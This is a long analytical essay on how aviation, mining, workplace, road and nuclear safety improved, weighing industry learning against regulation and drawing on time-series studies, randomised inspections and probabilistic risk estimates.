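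The FAA was often slow to act even when investigators told it what to do. Of the 71 aviation recommendations the NTSB made in 1977, 56 were still awaiting FAA action halfway through 1978, although the board said the FAA had responded acceptably to 72 percent of its recommendations since 1967. The FAA was even slower to address the danger of fire after a crash. In 1961, all 79 people aboard a Lockheed Constellation survived its impact in Virginia, but 77 of them died of carbon monoxide poisoning within minutes. Similar deaths followed in later crashes, yet by 1979 the United States still had no standard for smoke and toxic gas from burning cabin materials.

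### Nuclear operators inspect one another

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues for learning that an industry organises for itself, and describes industry consortia as key to better safety in aviation and nuclear power.

The nuclear industry had failed to pass on a warning of its own. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the reactor's condition and cut back its emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they realised the mistake in time. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wrote memos about the danger, but the company did not send clear instructions to its customers, which included the owner of Three Mile Island. In March 1979, the same type of valve stuck open there while the reactor was running at nearly full power. The operators made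 a similar mistake, and much of the core melted.

The accident at Three Mile Island is also the standard example of what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a normal accident. Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, trivial faults will occasionally combine into a disaster that nobody could have predicted. Downer adds that the same combination is unlikely to happen twice, so engineers can learn little from such accidents. The Davis-Besse incident weakens this claim, because an important part of the Three Mile Island combination had already occurred there.

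Later in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of equipment failures and operating mistakes, looks for those that could lead to something worse, and tells every plant what to change. It also sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who spend around two weeks watching people work and asking them why they do things the way they do.

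INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings private, but the heads of the operating companies see how their plants compare. An executive whose plant does badly has to face the people who run the others. Those other executives have good reason to care, because an accident at one company's reactor could turn the public against all of them.

Low ratings can also cost operators money, even if no accident occurs. The operators of American plants own the mutual company that insures the plants against damage, and it takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums.

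INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives left. INPO could embarrass managers, but it had far more influence once the NRC had used its power to stop them from selling electricity.

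The insurance also depends on government rules. The NRC requires operators to carry enough insurance to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a reactor after an accident. If damage from an accident at any American plant exceeds that plant's own insurance, federal law makes every operator help compensate the public. Operators would have had some interest in one another's safety without these rules, but the law gave them a direct financial stake in it.

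### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Aviation companies also held useful information that others couldn't see. In 1996 the Flight Safety Foundation began studying whether better use of existing data could improve airliner maintenance. The FAA wanted to know whether companies' private records contained lessons missing from public ones.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which brings together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, started work soon afterwards. Its analysts study groups of similar accidents, list measures that might have prevented them, and estimate how much risk each measure would remove and what it would cost. Members then agree on the most promising measures and commit to carrying them out. This lets the industry act on a pattern across many crashes without waiting for the next one.

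The FAA says fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. It credits CAST's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, though people often attribute the whole reduction to CAST.

Analysts usually calculate fatality risk by adding up the share of people aboard who died in each accident and dividing by the number of flights. Suppose two periods each have 10 million flights. In the first, two crashes kill everyone aboard, so the shares total 2 and the risk is 1 in 5 million flights. In the second, one crash kills half the people aboard, so the total is 0.5 and the risk is 1 in 20 million. Fatality risk has fallen by 75 percent, although the number of fatal crashes has fallen by only half.

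The years chosen also matter. American airlines had almost no deaths in 1998, so the baseline must be an average that includes worse years, probably those of the mid-1990s. The decade also ended shortly before an airliner crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009.

Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, says there is no consensus on how best to measure the risk of flying. But his comparison of 1994–96 with 2007–15, which includes the Buffalo crash, shows death risk per flight falling by about 95 percent, so the improvement was large. The 83 percent figure is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't show how much of the fall would have happened without CAST.

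CAST's analysts did try to estimate the effect of their measures separately. They judged how likely each measure would have been to prevent past accidents, then adjusted for how many aircraft would have it. This comes closer to estimating CAST's contribution, but it relies on experts' opinions about what would have happened.

### How much of the learning was compulsory

Supporters of this view sometimes present industry learning as an alternative to regulation. Much of it, however, depends on duties that governments imposed.

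| Stage | What the law requires in the United States | What depends on choice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Airlines must report accidents and carry flight recorders | Pilots report many near misses voluntarily |
| Finding the cause | An independent public body investigates | Companies decide how openly to discuss their own mistakes |
| Choosing a remedy | The regulator must approve important design changes | Engineers devise the change and may go further than required |
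| Refitting aircraft | Airworthiness directives bind every operator of the affected type | Airlines can act on a manufacturer's advice before an order |

Even CAST relied partly on mandatory rules. One of its first measures was a terrain warning system that compares an aircraft's position with a digital map. In 2000 the FAA issued a rule requiring airliners to carry such a system by 2005. Boeing describes CAST as including government officials as well as industry.

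The NTSB has no power over the airlines or the FAA. Its vice-chairman in 1979, Elwood Driver, said, "We regulate by raised eyebrows." Keeping investigators separate from regulators means that nobody has to judge their own rules after a crash, but also that the findings are applied to every aircraft only if someone else acts. Washington Monthly argued that airlines had little incentive to buy safer cabin materials, partly because lives saved don't appear on a balance sheet.

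Some companies did act without an order. An FAA official said that Boeing's standards for its new aircraft in 1979 were higher than those already in use. That supports the view that learning can raise standards before regulation does, at least among the leading manufacturers.

The reply from regulation doesn't refute the strongest part of Downer's argument. No official could have written a good rule about the Aloha cracks before engineers understood how such cracks joined up. A law can require a company to investigate an accident, but it can't specify in advance what the investigators will find. Downer also thinks manufacturers had to delay attractive innovations and spend money on remote dangers, often without numbers to justify the decision. Regulators could encourage these choices, but much still depended on managers' judgment.

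As accidents become rarer, companies have fewer to learn from. They can study near misses instead, but these are harder to recognise. Some are obvious, such as the 747 that cleared a hotel near Heathrow by a few feet in 1989, which Downer recalls in a review published by LSE. But a controller who almost confuses two aircraft's call signs may never notice how close they came to a disaster.

Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley used records from 1990 to 2007 to test whether American airlines learn from accidents and near misses. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports their finding that airlines had fewer accidents after earlier accidents, whether their own or another airline's, and after near misses that looked dangerous. They didn't improve after near misses that lacked an obvious sign of danger.

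## What happened to deaths and injuries when rules were imposed

To tell whether a safety rule reduced deaths and injuries, researchers need to estimate how far they would have fallen without it. Advocates of regulation often leave out this comparison. Public Citizen's *Five Rules That Save Workers' Lives*, published by an American consumer group, links a 1969 safety law to a rapid 50 percent fall in the death rate among coal miners. It also credits a rule on excavations with cutting the death rate from cave-ins by 40 percent. The Cato Institute's *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources*, by contrast, argues that no reliable evidence shows that a 1977 law made American mines safer.

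### Separating a rule from the trend

A decline already under way can make a useless rule look effective. If deaths were falling by 4 percent a year anyway, they would be about a third lower after ten years (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66) and 40 percent lower after twelve or thirteen.

Timing can further exaggerate the apparent effect of a rule. Legislatures often act after a disaster, when the death rate is unusually high, so a return to the usual rate looks like progress. Congress passed the 1969 coal law about a year after an explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia.

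Researchers often deal with the trend by using an interrupted time-series model. It extends the old trend past the date of the rule and measures how far the real figures depart from it. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a paper on school closures during the Covid-19 pandemic, gives the usual equation:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃TXₜ + εₜ

For a safety rule, Yₜ would be the death rate in year t. T counts the years from the date of the rule, so it is negative beforehand and zero when the rule takes effect. Xₜ is 0 before the rule and 1 afterwards. The other terms measure the following:

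- β₀ is the death rate that the old trend predicts for the date of the rule.
- β₁ is the yearly change before the rule.
- β₂ is the sudden step up or down when the rule arrives.
- β₃ is the change in the yearly trend afterwards.
- εₜ is whatever the model fails to explain in that year.

Suppose an industry has 100 deaths a year when a rule takes effect, and the number has been falling by 4 a year. The rule immediately cuts annual deaths by 10 (β₂ = −10) and makes them fall by an extra 2 each year (β₃ = −2). Five years later, annual deaths are 100 − 20 − 10 − 10 = 60. They would have been 80 under the old trend, so the rule accounts for half of the 40-death drop.

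Researchers using the model assume that the old trend would have continued without the rule, so their estimate of the rule's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The estimate can also be too low if companies complied before the deadline. When researchers can find similar workplaces that the rule didn't cover, comparing against those is better.

### Three coal mine laws

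Under a 1941 law, federal inspectors could enter American coal mines but had almost no power to compel changes. A 1952 law gave them some powers, mainly over mines with at least 15 workers. The 1969 law was much tougher. Before it, inspectors had to give an operator 90 days to correct a violation that wasn't an imminent danger. Under the new law, they had to order miners out of the affected area if the violation could contribute to a hazard. Operators faced fines of up to $10,000 for each violation, and up to a year in prison for a wilful one.

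Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, tested all three laws using an interrupted time-series model with separate terms for each law. They found that the 1941 and 1969 laws significantly reduced the death rate but did not find the same for the 1952 law.

The 1969 result is unsurprising, since that law had real penalties. The 1941 result is odd, because the law with the weakest powers apparently worked and its stronger successor didn't. Lewis-Beck and Alford list five conditions that seemed to affect a law's success: its provisions, enforcement, target population, goals and "birth order". Perhaps the first inspectors found the faults that were easiest to fix. But the United States entered the Second World War within months of the 1941 law, and a national time series can't easily separate the law's effects from the war's.

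Henderson (1976), in *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining*, agreed that the 1952 law had no effect on injuries but disagreed about the 1969 law. He fitted a trend to the years 1940–69, extended it to 1973 and compared the result with the actual deaths.

| Year | Deaths per million hours worked: predicted | Actual | Deaths per million tons of coal: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
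| 1970 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 1971 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 1972 | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 1973 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

By 1973, deaths per hour were 53 percent below the prediction, a statistically significant difference. Deaths per ton were 19 percent below it, which was within the margin of error. Henderson preferred the figures per ton and concluded that the law had not reduced deaths.

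He reasoned that the law made miners spend time on compliance, which was safer than digging coal. If two hours of every eight-hour shift went to risk-free paperwork, deaths per hour would fall by a quarter even if digging stayed just as dangerous. He remarked that a mine could also lower its reported rate by overstating its hours.

This is a good reason to look at deaths per ton alongside deaths per hour, but not in place of them. A miner who spends a quarter of each shift out of danger has a lower chance of dying that year. Deaths per ton instead measure whether the country loses fewer miners for the same amount of coal.

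Even on the measure he preferred, "no effect" is too strong a conclusion. Deaths per ton went from 27 percent above the prediction in 1970 to 19 percent below it in 1973. The margin of error for 1973 ran from 0.33 to 0.57, so the law would have had to cut deaths per ton by almost a quarter for the test to detect an effect. Four years of data were too few to show whether the improvement would last.

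Weeks and Fox (1983) used a longer data series in *Fatality rates and regulatory policies in bituminous coal mining, United States, 1959-1981*. In the eleven years before the 1969 law, the death rate had changed little for underground miners and had been rising for surface miners. Both rates fell after the law took effect, then rose from 1979 into the first half of 1982. Weeks and Fox argued from the later rise that the rules should not be relaxed. The fall after the law is hard to attribute to an existing trend, because neither rate had been falling much before it. The later rise is weaker evidence, since it covers only about three years and other things were changing in the mines.

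One of those changes, a shift to fewer and larger mines, had begun in the 1960s. The number of underground mines of this kind fell from 6,229 in 1965 to 1,737 in 1973, while the average number of workers per mine rose from 18 to 64. Henderson attributes much of this to the 1969 law and to amendments in force from 1966, which extended federal rules to the smallest mines. Ventilation, emergency shelters and second exits cost more per worker in a small mine, so many small mines closed. If those mines were more dangerous than the rest, their closure would have lowered the average death rate even if no surviving mine had become safer, and the rules would still have caused the fall.

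### Inspecting the same mines more often

Studies of individual mines avoid some of the problems with national totals. Boden (1985), in *Government regulation of occupational safety*, analysed 535 underground coal mines in 1973–75, soon after the tougher law took effect. He estimated that 25 percent more inspections would have reduced fatal accidents by 13 percent. The inspections were not randomly assigned, so the estimate depends on how well his model accounted for differences between the mines.

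Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied what happens after a miner is killed. Inspections and penalties increase, and less serious accidents fall by 14 percent. There is no significant change in severe accidents, but these are rarer, which makes a real change harder to detect. The fall in less serious accidents is as consistent with learning as with regulation, because frightened managers and miners may take more care after a death, with or without an inspector.

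### Inspections by lottery

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), created under a 1970 law, regulates most American workplaces outside mining. Its inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has been hurt or has complained. AISP's *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (2014) explains that inspected workplaces may therefore differ from others in ways researchers can't see. A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces might find more injuries at the inspected ones even if inspections were preventing injuries.

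California's safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which let researchers avoid this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had picked at random with 409 similar ones that it had not. All were in high-injury industries, and the data covered 1996 to 2006.

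They measured the change in injuries at each workplace and subtracted the change at the comparison workplaces over the same period. For example, if injuries fell by 15 percent in the first group and 6 percent in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be a reduction of about 9 percentage points. This removes any trend that the two groups share.

After an inspection, injuries fell by an average of 9.5 percent and the cost of compensating injured workers fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment, credit ratings or company survival. They counted injuries from compensation claims, so a change in workers' willingness to claim could have affected the results.

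This study was only partly randomised, although people often call it a randomised trial. California chose which companies to inspect at random, but a US Department of Labor review noted that the researchers didn't know the full list it had drawn from, so they built a comparison group by matching companies by industry and region. Some of the comparison companies may have been on the random list too, because inspectors could decide not to visit. The department rated the evidence as "moderate", while accepting that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

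Results were less encouraging for a larger federal programme, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting, which sent letters to workplaces with high injury rates and inspected some of them. The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) used both a randomised trial and a comparison of workplaces around the injury-rate cut-off for enforcement. Neither found a statistically significant effect of the letters or the inspections on injuries or compliance. Large effects are therefore unlikely, but smaller ones could have gone undetected, and the evaluators pointed out that the results don't prove the programme was useless.

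Levine, Toffel and Johnson ran a separate trial of the same programme, using 13,251 workplaces that had entered OSHA's lottery between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the trial, reports the result of the preplanned analysis in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Workplaces selected for inspection had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work over about four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would appear about 7 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cut-off for statistical significance.

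Only about 80 percent of the workplaces chosen for inspection received one. Allowing for this raises the estimated reduction in serious injuries to 4 percent, or 0.8 fewer per inspection. OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the comparison workplaces within the following three years, which would have hidden some of the benefit.

The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger effect, with each inspection leading to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. The longer period accounts for some of the difference, and the treatment of comparison workplaces that were inspected later may also contribute. The original 3 percent is the safer figure, because the researchers committed to that analysis before they saw the results. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so it spent roughly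 $4,250 to prevent each serious injury on the lower estimate and $1,400 on the higher one, not counting employers' costs.

These trials all measure the effect of one more inspection in a country that already has safety laws. The workplaces that weren't randomly selected had to follow the same rules and could still expect an inspection one day. The effect of the whole system, compared with no regulation, could therefore be much larger.

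### Commuter airlines after 1978

In the late 1970s, small American commuter airlines were at least six times as dangerous as the large jet airlines. The FAA overhauled the safety rules for commuter airlines in 1978, with new requirements for pilots' training and qualifications, maintenance and safety equipment. By the mid-1990s, according to Savage, the risk to commuter airline passengers was approaching the risk to passengers on the large airlines.

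The large airlines are a useful comparison group because they flew in the same country and their accident rate stopped improving after 1980. Better weather forecasts or air traffic control would probably have helped both groups, so something specific to commuter airlines must have changed, and the new rules are an obvious candidate.

But the airlines had also changed their aircraft. About three quarters of the commuter fleet had piston engines in 1978, but by 1994 almost three quarters had turboprops, which are more reliable. Aircraft with fewer than 20 seats carried 80 percent of the traffic in 1978 and 21 percent in 1994. Savage considers the switch to larger turboprops, which he attributes to growing demand, the main explanation, although he also credits the rules.

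Separating the two causes would require accident rates for the same type of aircraft before and after 1978. If piston aircraft became much safer once their pilots had better training, the rules explain much of the improvement, but if each type's accident rate barely changed, the new fleet explains nearly all of it. The totals can't show which happened, so this case is weaker evidence for regulation than its timing suggests.

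### Cars and the drivers inside them

The US government's road safety agency estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Seat belts account for more than 330,000 of those lives. The other technologies include air bags, child seats and electronic stability control, which helps a driver who is losing control.

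The figure is an estimate from a statistical model, which Kahane describes in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*. The model starts with actual deaths and adds back the people whom safety equipment is estimated to have saved. For example, if belts halve the risk of death in a crash and 100 people wearing them died, the model estimates that 200 would have died without belts, so belts saved 100.

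Even if the calculation is right, it measures the effect of the technology, and regulation may have caused only part of that effect. It starts in 1960, several years before the first federal standards for cars. Manufacturers fitted some of the equipment before anyone required it, and people have to choose to wear a seat belt. The share due to regulation depends on how many cars would have had the equipment without the rules, which the total doesn't show.

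The calculation also assumes that the same crashes would have happened without the equipment. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that this was wrong because drivers who feel protected may drive faster or pay less attention, an effect called risk compensation. He used trends from before the federal standards to predict later deaths, much as Henderson did for coal. He found that deaths inside cars were lower than predicted but pedestrian deaths were higher, and concluded that drivers had cancelled out essentially the whole benefit.

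If Peltzman was right, the number of people who die on the roads depends largely on how much risk drivers will tolerate. Drivers would respond to safer cars mostly by driving more aggressively, until they faced as much danger as they were willing to accept. Equipment rules alone could not then produce a lasting fall in deaths, which would require people to become less tolerant of risk.

Later research mostly did not support complete cancellation. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham found some risk compensation but judged that the protective effect of the standards was much larger. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav published a better test in 2003, using mandatory seat belt laws. American states had introduced these laws at different times, so states with a law could be compared with states without one. Belt use rose and deaths inside cars fell, with no significant increase in deaths among people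 outside them. However, the laws saved fewer lives than the government had estimated.

These results fit the idea that compensation depends on whether people notice the protection. Drivers can feel better brakes and may follow the car ahead more closely because of them, but few think about a steering column that collapses in a crash. The evidence from belt laws covers only whether people drove differently once they had to buckle up, so it can't rule out compensation for every device in Peltzman's data. But it does make it unlikely that compensation generally cancels the whole benefit of a safety rule.

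### Which rules have measurable effects

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies published up to 2015, about a third of them of high quality. Changes to equipment and the physical workplace reduced injuries most, especially when workers didn't have to decide whether to use the protection. Legislation and enforcement also helped, but their effects were small. Enforcement worked more consistently than legislation. An earlier review discussed in the paper found no clear benefit from safety rules in construction.

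There is still little research on such a large area of government. *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*, a map of the available evidence, includes only 28 primary studies of effects, most of them not randomised.

| What changed | Comparison | Change in harm | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal laws of 1941, 1952 and 1969 | Earlier national trend | Significant fall after the 1941 and 1969 laws only | The war and the closure of small mines |
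| 25% more coal mine inspections, 1973–75 | Differences among 535 mines | 13% fewer fatal accidents | Inspections were not random |
| California inspections, 1996–2006 | 409 matched workplaces | 9.5% fewer injuries | Comparison group was not random |
| Federal inspections, 2001–10 | Workplaces not chosen in the lottery | 3% fewer serious injuries | Narrowly missed statistical significance |
| Commuter airline rules, 1978 | Large airlines | Risk fell from six times theirs to near parity | New aircraft |
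| Car safety technology, 1960–2012 | Calculated deaths without it | 613,501 lives saved | Credits technology, whether or not a rule required it |

The effects appear to differ in size largely because the studies measured different things. The largest effects appear where an industry changed its equipment, but there it is hardest to separate the effect of regulation from that of engineering. The smallest come from the lottery trials, which are the most reliable but tested only an extra visit. The studies therefore don't establish that regulation can reduce injuries by only a few percent, or that it saved 600,000 lives.

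Enforcement seems to matter, though the coal laws are only a rough guide. A clear break in the death rate followed the tough law of 1969 but not the milder one of 1952, and the 1941 law doesn't fit the pattern. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* reports an analysis by Andersen and colleagues that pooled several studies. Inspections cut employers' odds of breaking safety rules by 35 percent, but cut the odds of a compensation claim by only 4 percent. Employers evidently responded to inspectors, but many injuries must have had causes that the rules didn't cover or that compliance couldn't remove.

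A required device can be more effective than an inspection because it keeps working after the inspector leaves. It helps if the device protects people automatically, as a guard fixed over a blade does even when a worker is careless. A rule requiring goggles works only if workers put them on. The advantage of built-in protection is the most useful finding for anyone writing a standard, but it applies only where engineers know which hazard to guard against.

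The evidence for targeting the worst performers is mixed. The federal programme already targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, and the measured effect was still small. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted the greatest benefit. Sending them where the model predicted the most injuries would have done nearly as well. Targeting dangerous workplaces therefore makes sense if inspectors can predict which ones will still be dangerous next year.

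### From injuries to tolerance and disasters

All of these studies measure harm, so they offer only indirect evidence about risk tolerance. The California inspections reduced injuries with no detectable loss of sales or jobs. If the improvements were that cheap, employers and workers may have overlooked them until an inspector arrived, rather than knowingly accepted the risk.

The studies also depend on accidents being common. Researchers comparing two equal groups need roughly 1,500 accidents in one and 1,350 in the other to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent reduction at the usual level of significance. American workplaces have enough injuries for such a comparison. Reactor meltdowns and oil platform explosions are too rare for anyone to test in the same way whether a rule reduces them.

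Fewer injuries don't necessarily mean fewer disasters. A coal mine can prevent broken arms with better handrails and still let methane build up until it explodes. Rules that address the causes of both injuries and disasters may reduce both, but an inspector who concentrates on the most common injuries could fail to reduce the worst danger.

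## Why estimated accident risk at US reactors fell

By 2016, light-water reactors, the standard type in the US, had run there for about 3,840 reactor-years with one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*). A single accident can't show a trend, so the evidence for a fall in risk comes mostly from calculations. By the industry's figures, the average reactor's yearly chance of core damage has fallen about tenfold since the early 1990s.

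All the proposed causes were present in those years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposed new rules, engineers removed weak points, plants that ran without interruption earned more, and operators shared information through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Analysts also improved their data and models, which can lower an estimate without making a plant safer.

### How analysts calculate core damage frequency

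A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts with a list of initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. For each one, analysts draw an event tree, whose branches show what happens if each safety system works or fails. To estimate how likely a system is to fail, they draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to individual pumps, valves and human mistakes. They take failure rates from operating records where they can and use engineering judgment for events too rare to have a record.

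Suppose a reactor loses power from the grid once every 20 years on average. It has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails 5 percent of the time. If both fail, there is a 20 percent chance that the operators won't restore power before the fuel overheats.

1. Chance that both generators fail: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400.
2. Frequency of core damage from this cause: 0.05 power cuts a year × 0.0025 × 0.2 = 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000 a year.

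Analysts do this for every accident sequence they have identified and add up the results. The total is the core damage frequency (CDF).

If each generator failed only 2.5 percent of the time, the CDF would be 1 in 160,000, a quarter as high. The CDF would fall this much if the owner started maintaining the generators better, making the plant safer. It would fall just as much if the generators had always been that reliable and an analyst replaced a pessimistic guess with real data.

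### How far the estimate fell

In 1988 the NRC asked every owner to examine its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. The owners produced 74 probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) covering 106 reactors. Most accounts of the fall in estimated risk start from these results, which the industry dates to 1992.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, has published two estimates of the fall in average CDF. The 2001 paper that Markley circulated gives a nearly threefold fall from 1992 to 2000. *Safety and Operational Benefits of Risk-Informed Initiatives* (Gaertner, Canavan and True, 2008) gives averages of 3.2 in 100,000 per reactor-year in 2000 and 2.0 in 100,000 in 2005. It also reports a nearly fivefold fall from 1992 to 2005, which implies a 1992 average just under 1 in 10,000. The tenfold figure comes from *The Nexus Between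 Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade association.

The NRC is more guarded. In 2022 Mark Thaggard, who ran its risk analysis division, reviewed 51 measures of safety in *Perspective on Safety Improvements for Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*. He reported a large reduction in average core damage frequency (CDF) since the first plant examinations, but noted that the figure covered only internal events, which include equipment failures and operators' mistakes but not hazards such as earthquakes. He found that plants improved more between 1988 and 2000 than they did afterwards. He said only that the improvements "could be attributed to" rules and initiatives such as the station blackout rule. Thirty-two of the measures showed no clear trend, and one, the time taken to fix power cuts at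 plants, had got worse.

The fall is much smaller when analysts include fires, earthquakes and other hazards. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates of this kind for 61 reactors and found an average core damage risk of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with individual results ranging from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000. The average implied roughly one core damage accident every 200 years across the whole American fleet, compared with one every 100 years in similar studies from the mid-1990s.

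| Source | Period | Hazards covered | Fall in estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI's 2001 paper | 1992–2000 | Internal events | Nearly threefold |
| Gaertner and colleagues | 1992–2005 | Internal events | Nearly fivefold |
| Nuclear Energy Institute | Early 1990s to about 2020 | Probably internal events | Tenfold |
| Siu and colleagues | Mid-1990s to about 2016 | Internal events, fires, earthquakes and others | Twofold |

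The studies cover different years and plants, which explains some of the gap between tenfold and twofold. But a gap of this kind still makes sense, because better pump maintenance does not make earthquakes less frequent.

### Better plants or better data

The Nuclear Energy Institute tried to separate the effect of improved performance from that of improved modelling. It took six of the NRC's computer models, each representing a common type of plant, and ran each one twice, changing only the data on equipment failures and initiating events. One run used current data, and the other used data the NRC had published before the industry began to organise its work around risk estimates.

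The newer data lowered estimated CDF by a factor of 4.3 on average. The reductions ranged from 2.7-fold for an older General Electric design to 6.8-fold for a Westinghouse design. Less frequent initiating events accounted for a factor of 3.0, and more reliable components for a factor of 2.1. Equipment was out of service for testing and maintenance slightly more often, which offset a little of the gain.

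If the industry average fell tenfold and new data account for a factor of 4.3, the remaining factor of about 2.3 must come from new equipment, new procedures and changes in modelling. This division is rough because six models can't represent the whole industry.

Part of the factor of 3.0 is probably a correction of errors in the older data, although the institute treats the newer data as a record of better performance. Siu and colleagues note that early PRAs took the frequencies of initiating events from expert judgment, and that these estimates turned out to be higher than the frequencies in operating records. The older failure rates for components are more trustworthy, since they came from operating experience and the NRC's later checks broadly confirmed them.

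Gaertner and colleagues ran a similar test on a single NRC model, and the estimated core damage frequency (CDF) fell by a factor of about 4. The estimated risk from large pipe breaks fell by a factor of 14, and the risk from relief valves opening by mistake by a factor of 50. American power reactors have never had a large break in their main cooling pipes, so the lower estimate can't reflect an observed decline in such breaks. More reliable emergency pumps may explain some of the fall, but much of it must come from replacing a cautious guess with a less cautious one.

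Other evidence does show real improvement. Unplanned reactor shutdowns, which begin many accident sequences, fell by a factor of six between 1988 and 2019. "Significant events", which owners must report to the NRC, fell about tenfold per reactor during the 1990s. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022), the number per reactor has stayed near zero for more than 25 years. Counting these events doesn't require a model, but the counts can't show that the chance of a meltdown fell by the same factor, because most of the events come nowhere near a meltdown.

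*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear incidents and accidents worldwide, also found that their rate fell from the 1970s and then levelled off at about 2 to 3 events per 1,000 plants per year.

### What owners found in their own plants

Estimated risk fell most sharply just after the first plant examinations. US plant designers had concentrated on a few dramatic accidents, such as the sudden rupture of the largest cooling pipe. The PRAs showed that these accidents contributed relatively little to the risk, because designers had prepared for them thoroughly. More of the danger came from common events, such as an automatic shutdown, a power cut or a small leak, followed by several other failures.

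A pressurised reactor can shut down safely without the pumps that circulate its water, but the seals on those pumps need cooling water. If that supply fails during an ordinary power cut, the seals can leak and the reactor can lose coolant. To reduce this risk, some owners gave the seals a separate source of water, and others changed the instructions for stopping the pumps. At other plants, the largest reductions in risk came from protecting safety equipment against floods that could have disabled both the main system and its backup.

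Many of these changes were cheap, and EPRI says that owners made nearly all the changes it cites voluntarily. That supports the view that engineering and learning caused most of the fall in estimated risk. But the owners were examining their plants because the NRC had asked all of them to. Only a few companies had done PRAs on their own initiative in the early 1980s.

The NRC could also order changes if owners refused to make them. By 1976, regulators had required 64 upgrades at Humboldt Bay, a small Californian plant, according to *No Undue Risk*, the NRC's history of upgrades at operating plants. Owners often complained about the cost of such orders and doubted that they improved safety. An owner who found a serious weakness in 1992 therefore had a good reason to fix it before the NRC decided how it should be fixed.

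### The station blackout rule

A station blackout occurs when a plant loses power from both the grid and its own emergency generators. Many of the systems that remove heat from a reactor depend on that power, so a blackout could have severe consequences (Rubin 1988). The NRC listed blackouts as an unresolved safety issue in 1980 and issued a rule on them in 1988. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the industry, says in *Dark and Dangerous* that the NRC took more than a decade to overcome plant owners' objections.

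The rule required owners to keep their generators reliable, to show that their plants could cope without power for a set time, and to train staff to restore it. Every plant ended up able to cope for either four or eight hours.

The NRC's later evaluation, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule*, found that the estimated frequency of core damage from blackouts had fallen by an average of 3.2 in 100,000 per reactor-year, slightly more than the expected 2.6 in 100,000. Across 100 reactors, a reduction of 3.2 in 100,000 means about one fewer core damage accident every 310 years.

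Before the rule, only 11 of 78 surveyed plants had a formal programme for keeping their generators reliable, but 67 already had generators that worked at least 95 percent of the time. Afterwards, every plant had a programme, and only 3 of 102 fell below 95 percent. The rule therefore improved generator reliability mainly by raising the worst performers to a level most plants had already reached.

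Some owners made a larger change by buying extra power supplies. The NRC hadn't expected these purchases, which made up three quarters of the industry's costs, so its cost estimate was too low by a factor of four. The plants with the most power cuts and the worst weather improved most. But the new supplies also saved owners money by making it easier to get permission to keep a reactor running while they repaired a generator. Some might eventually have bought them for that reason alone.

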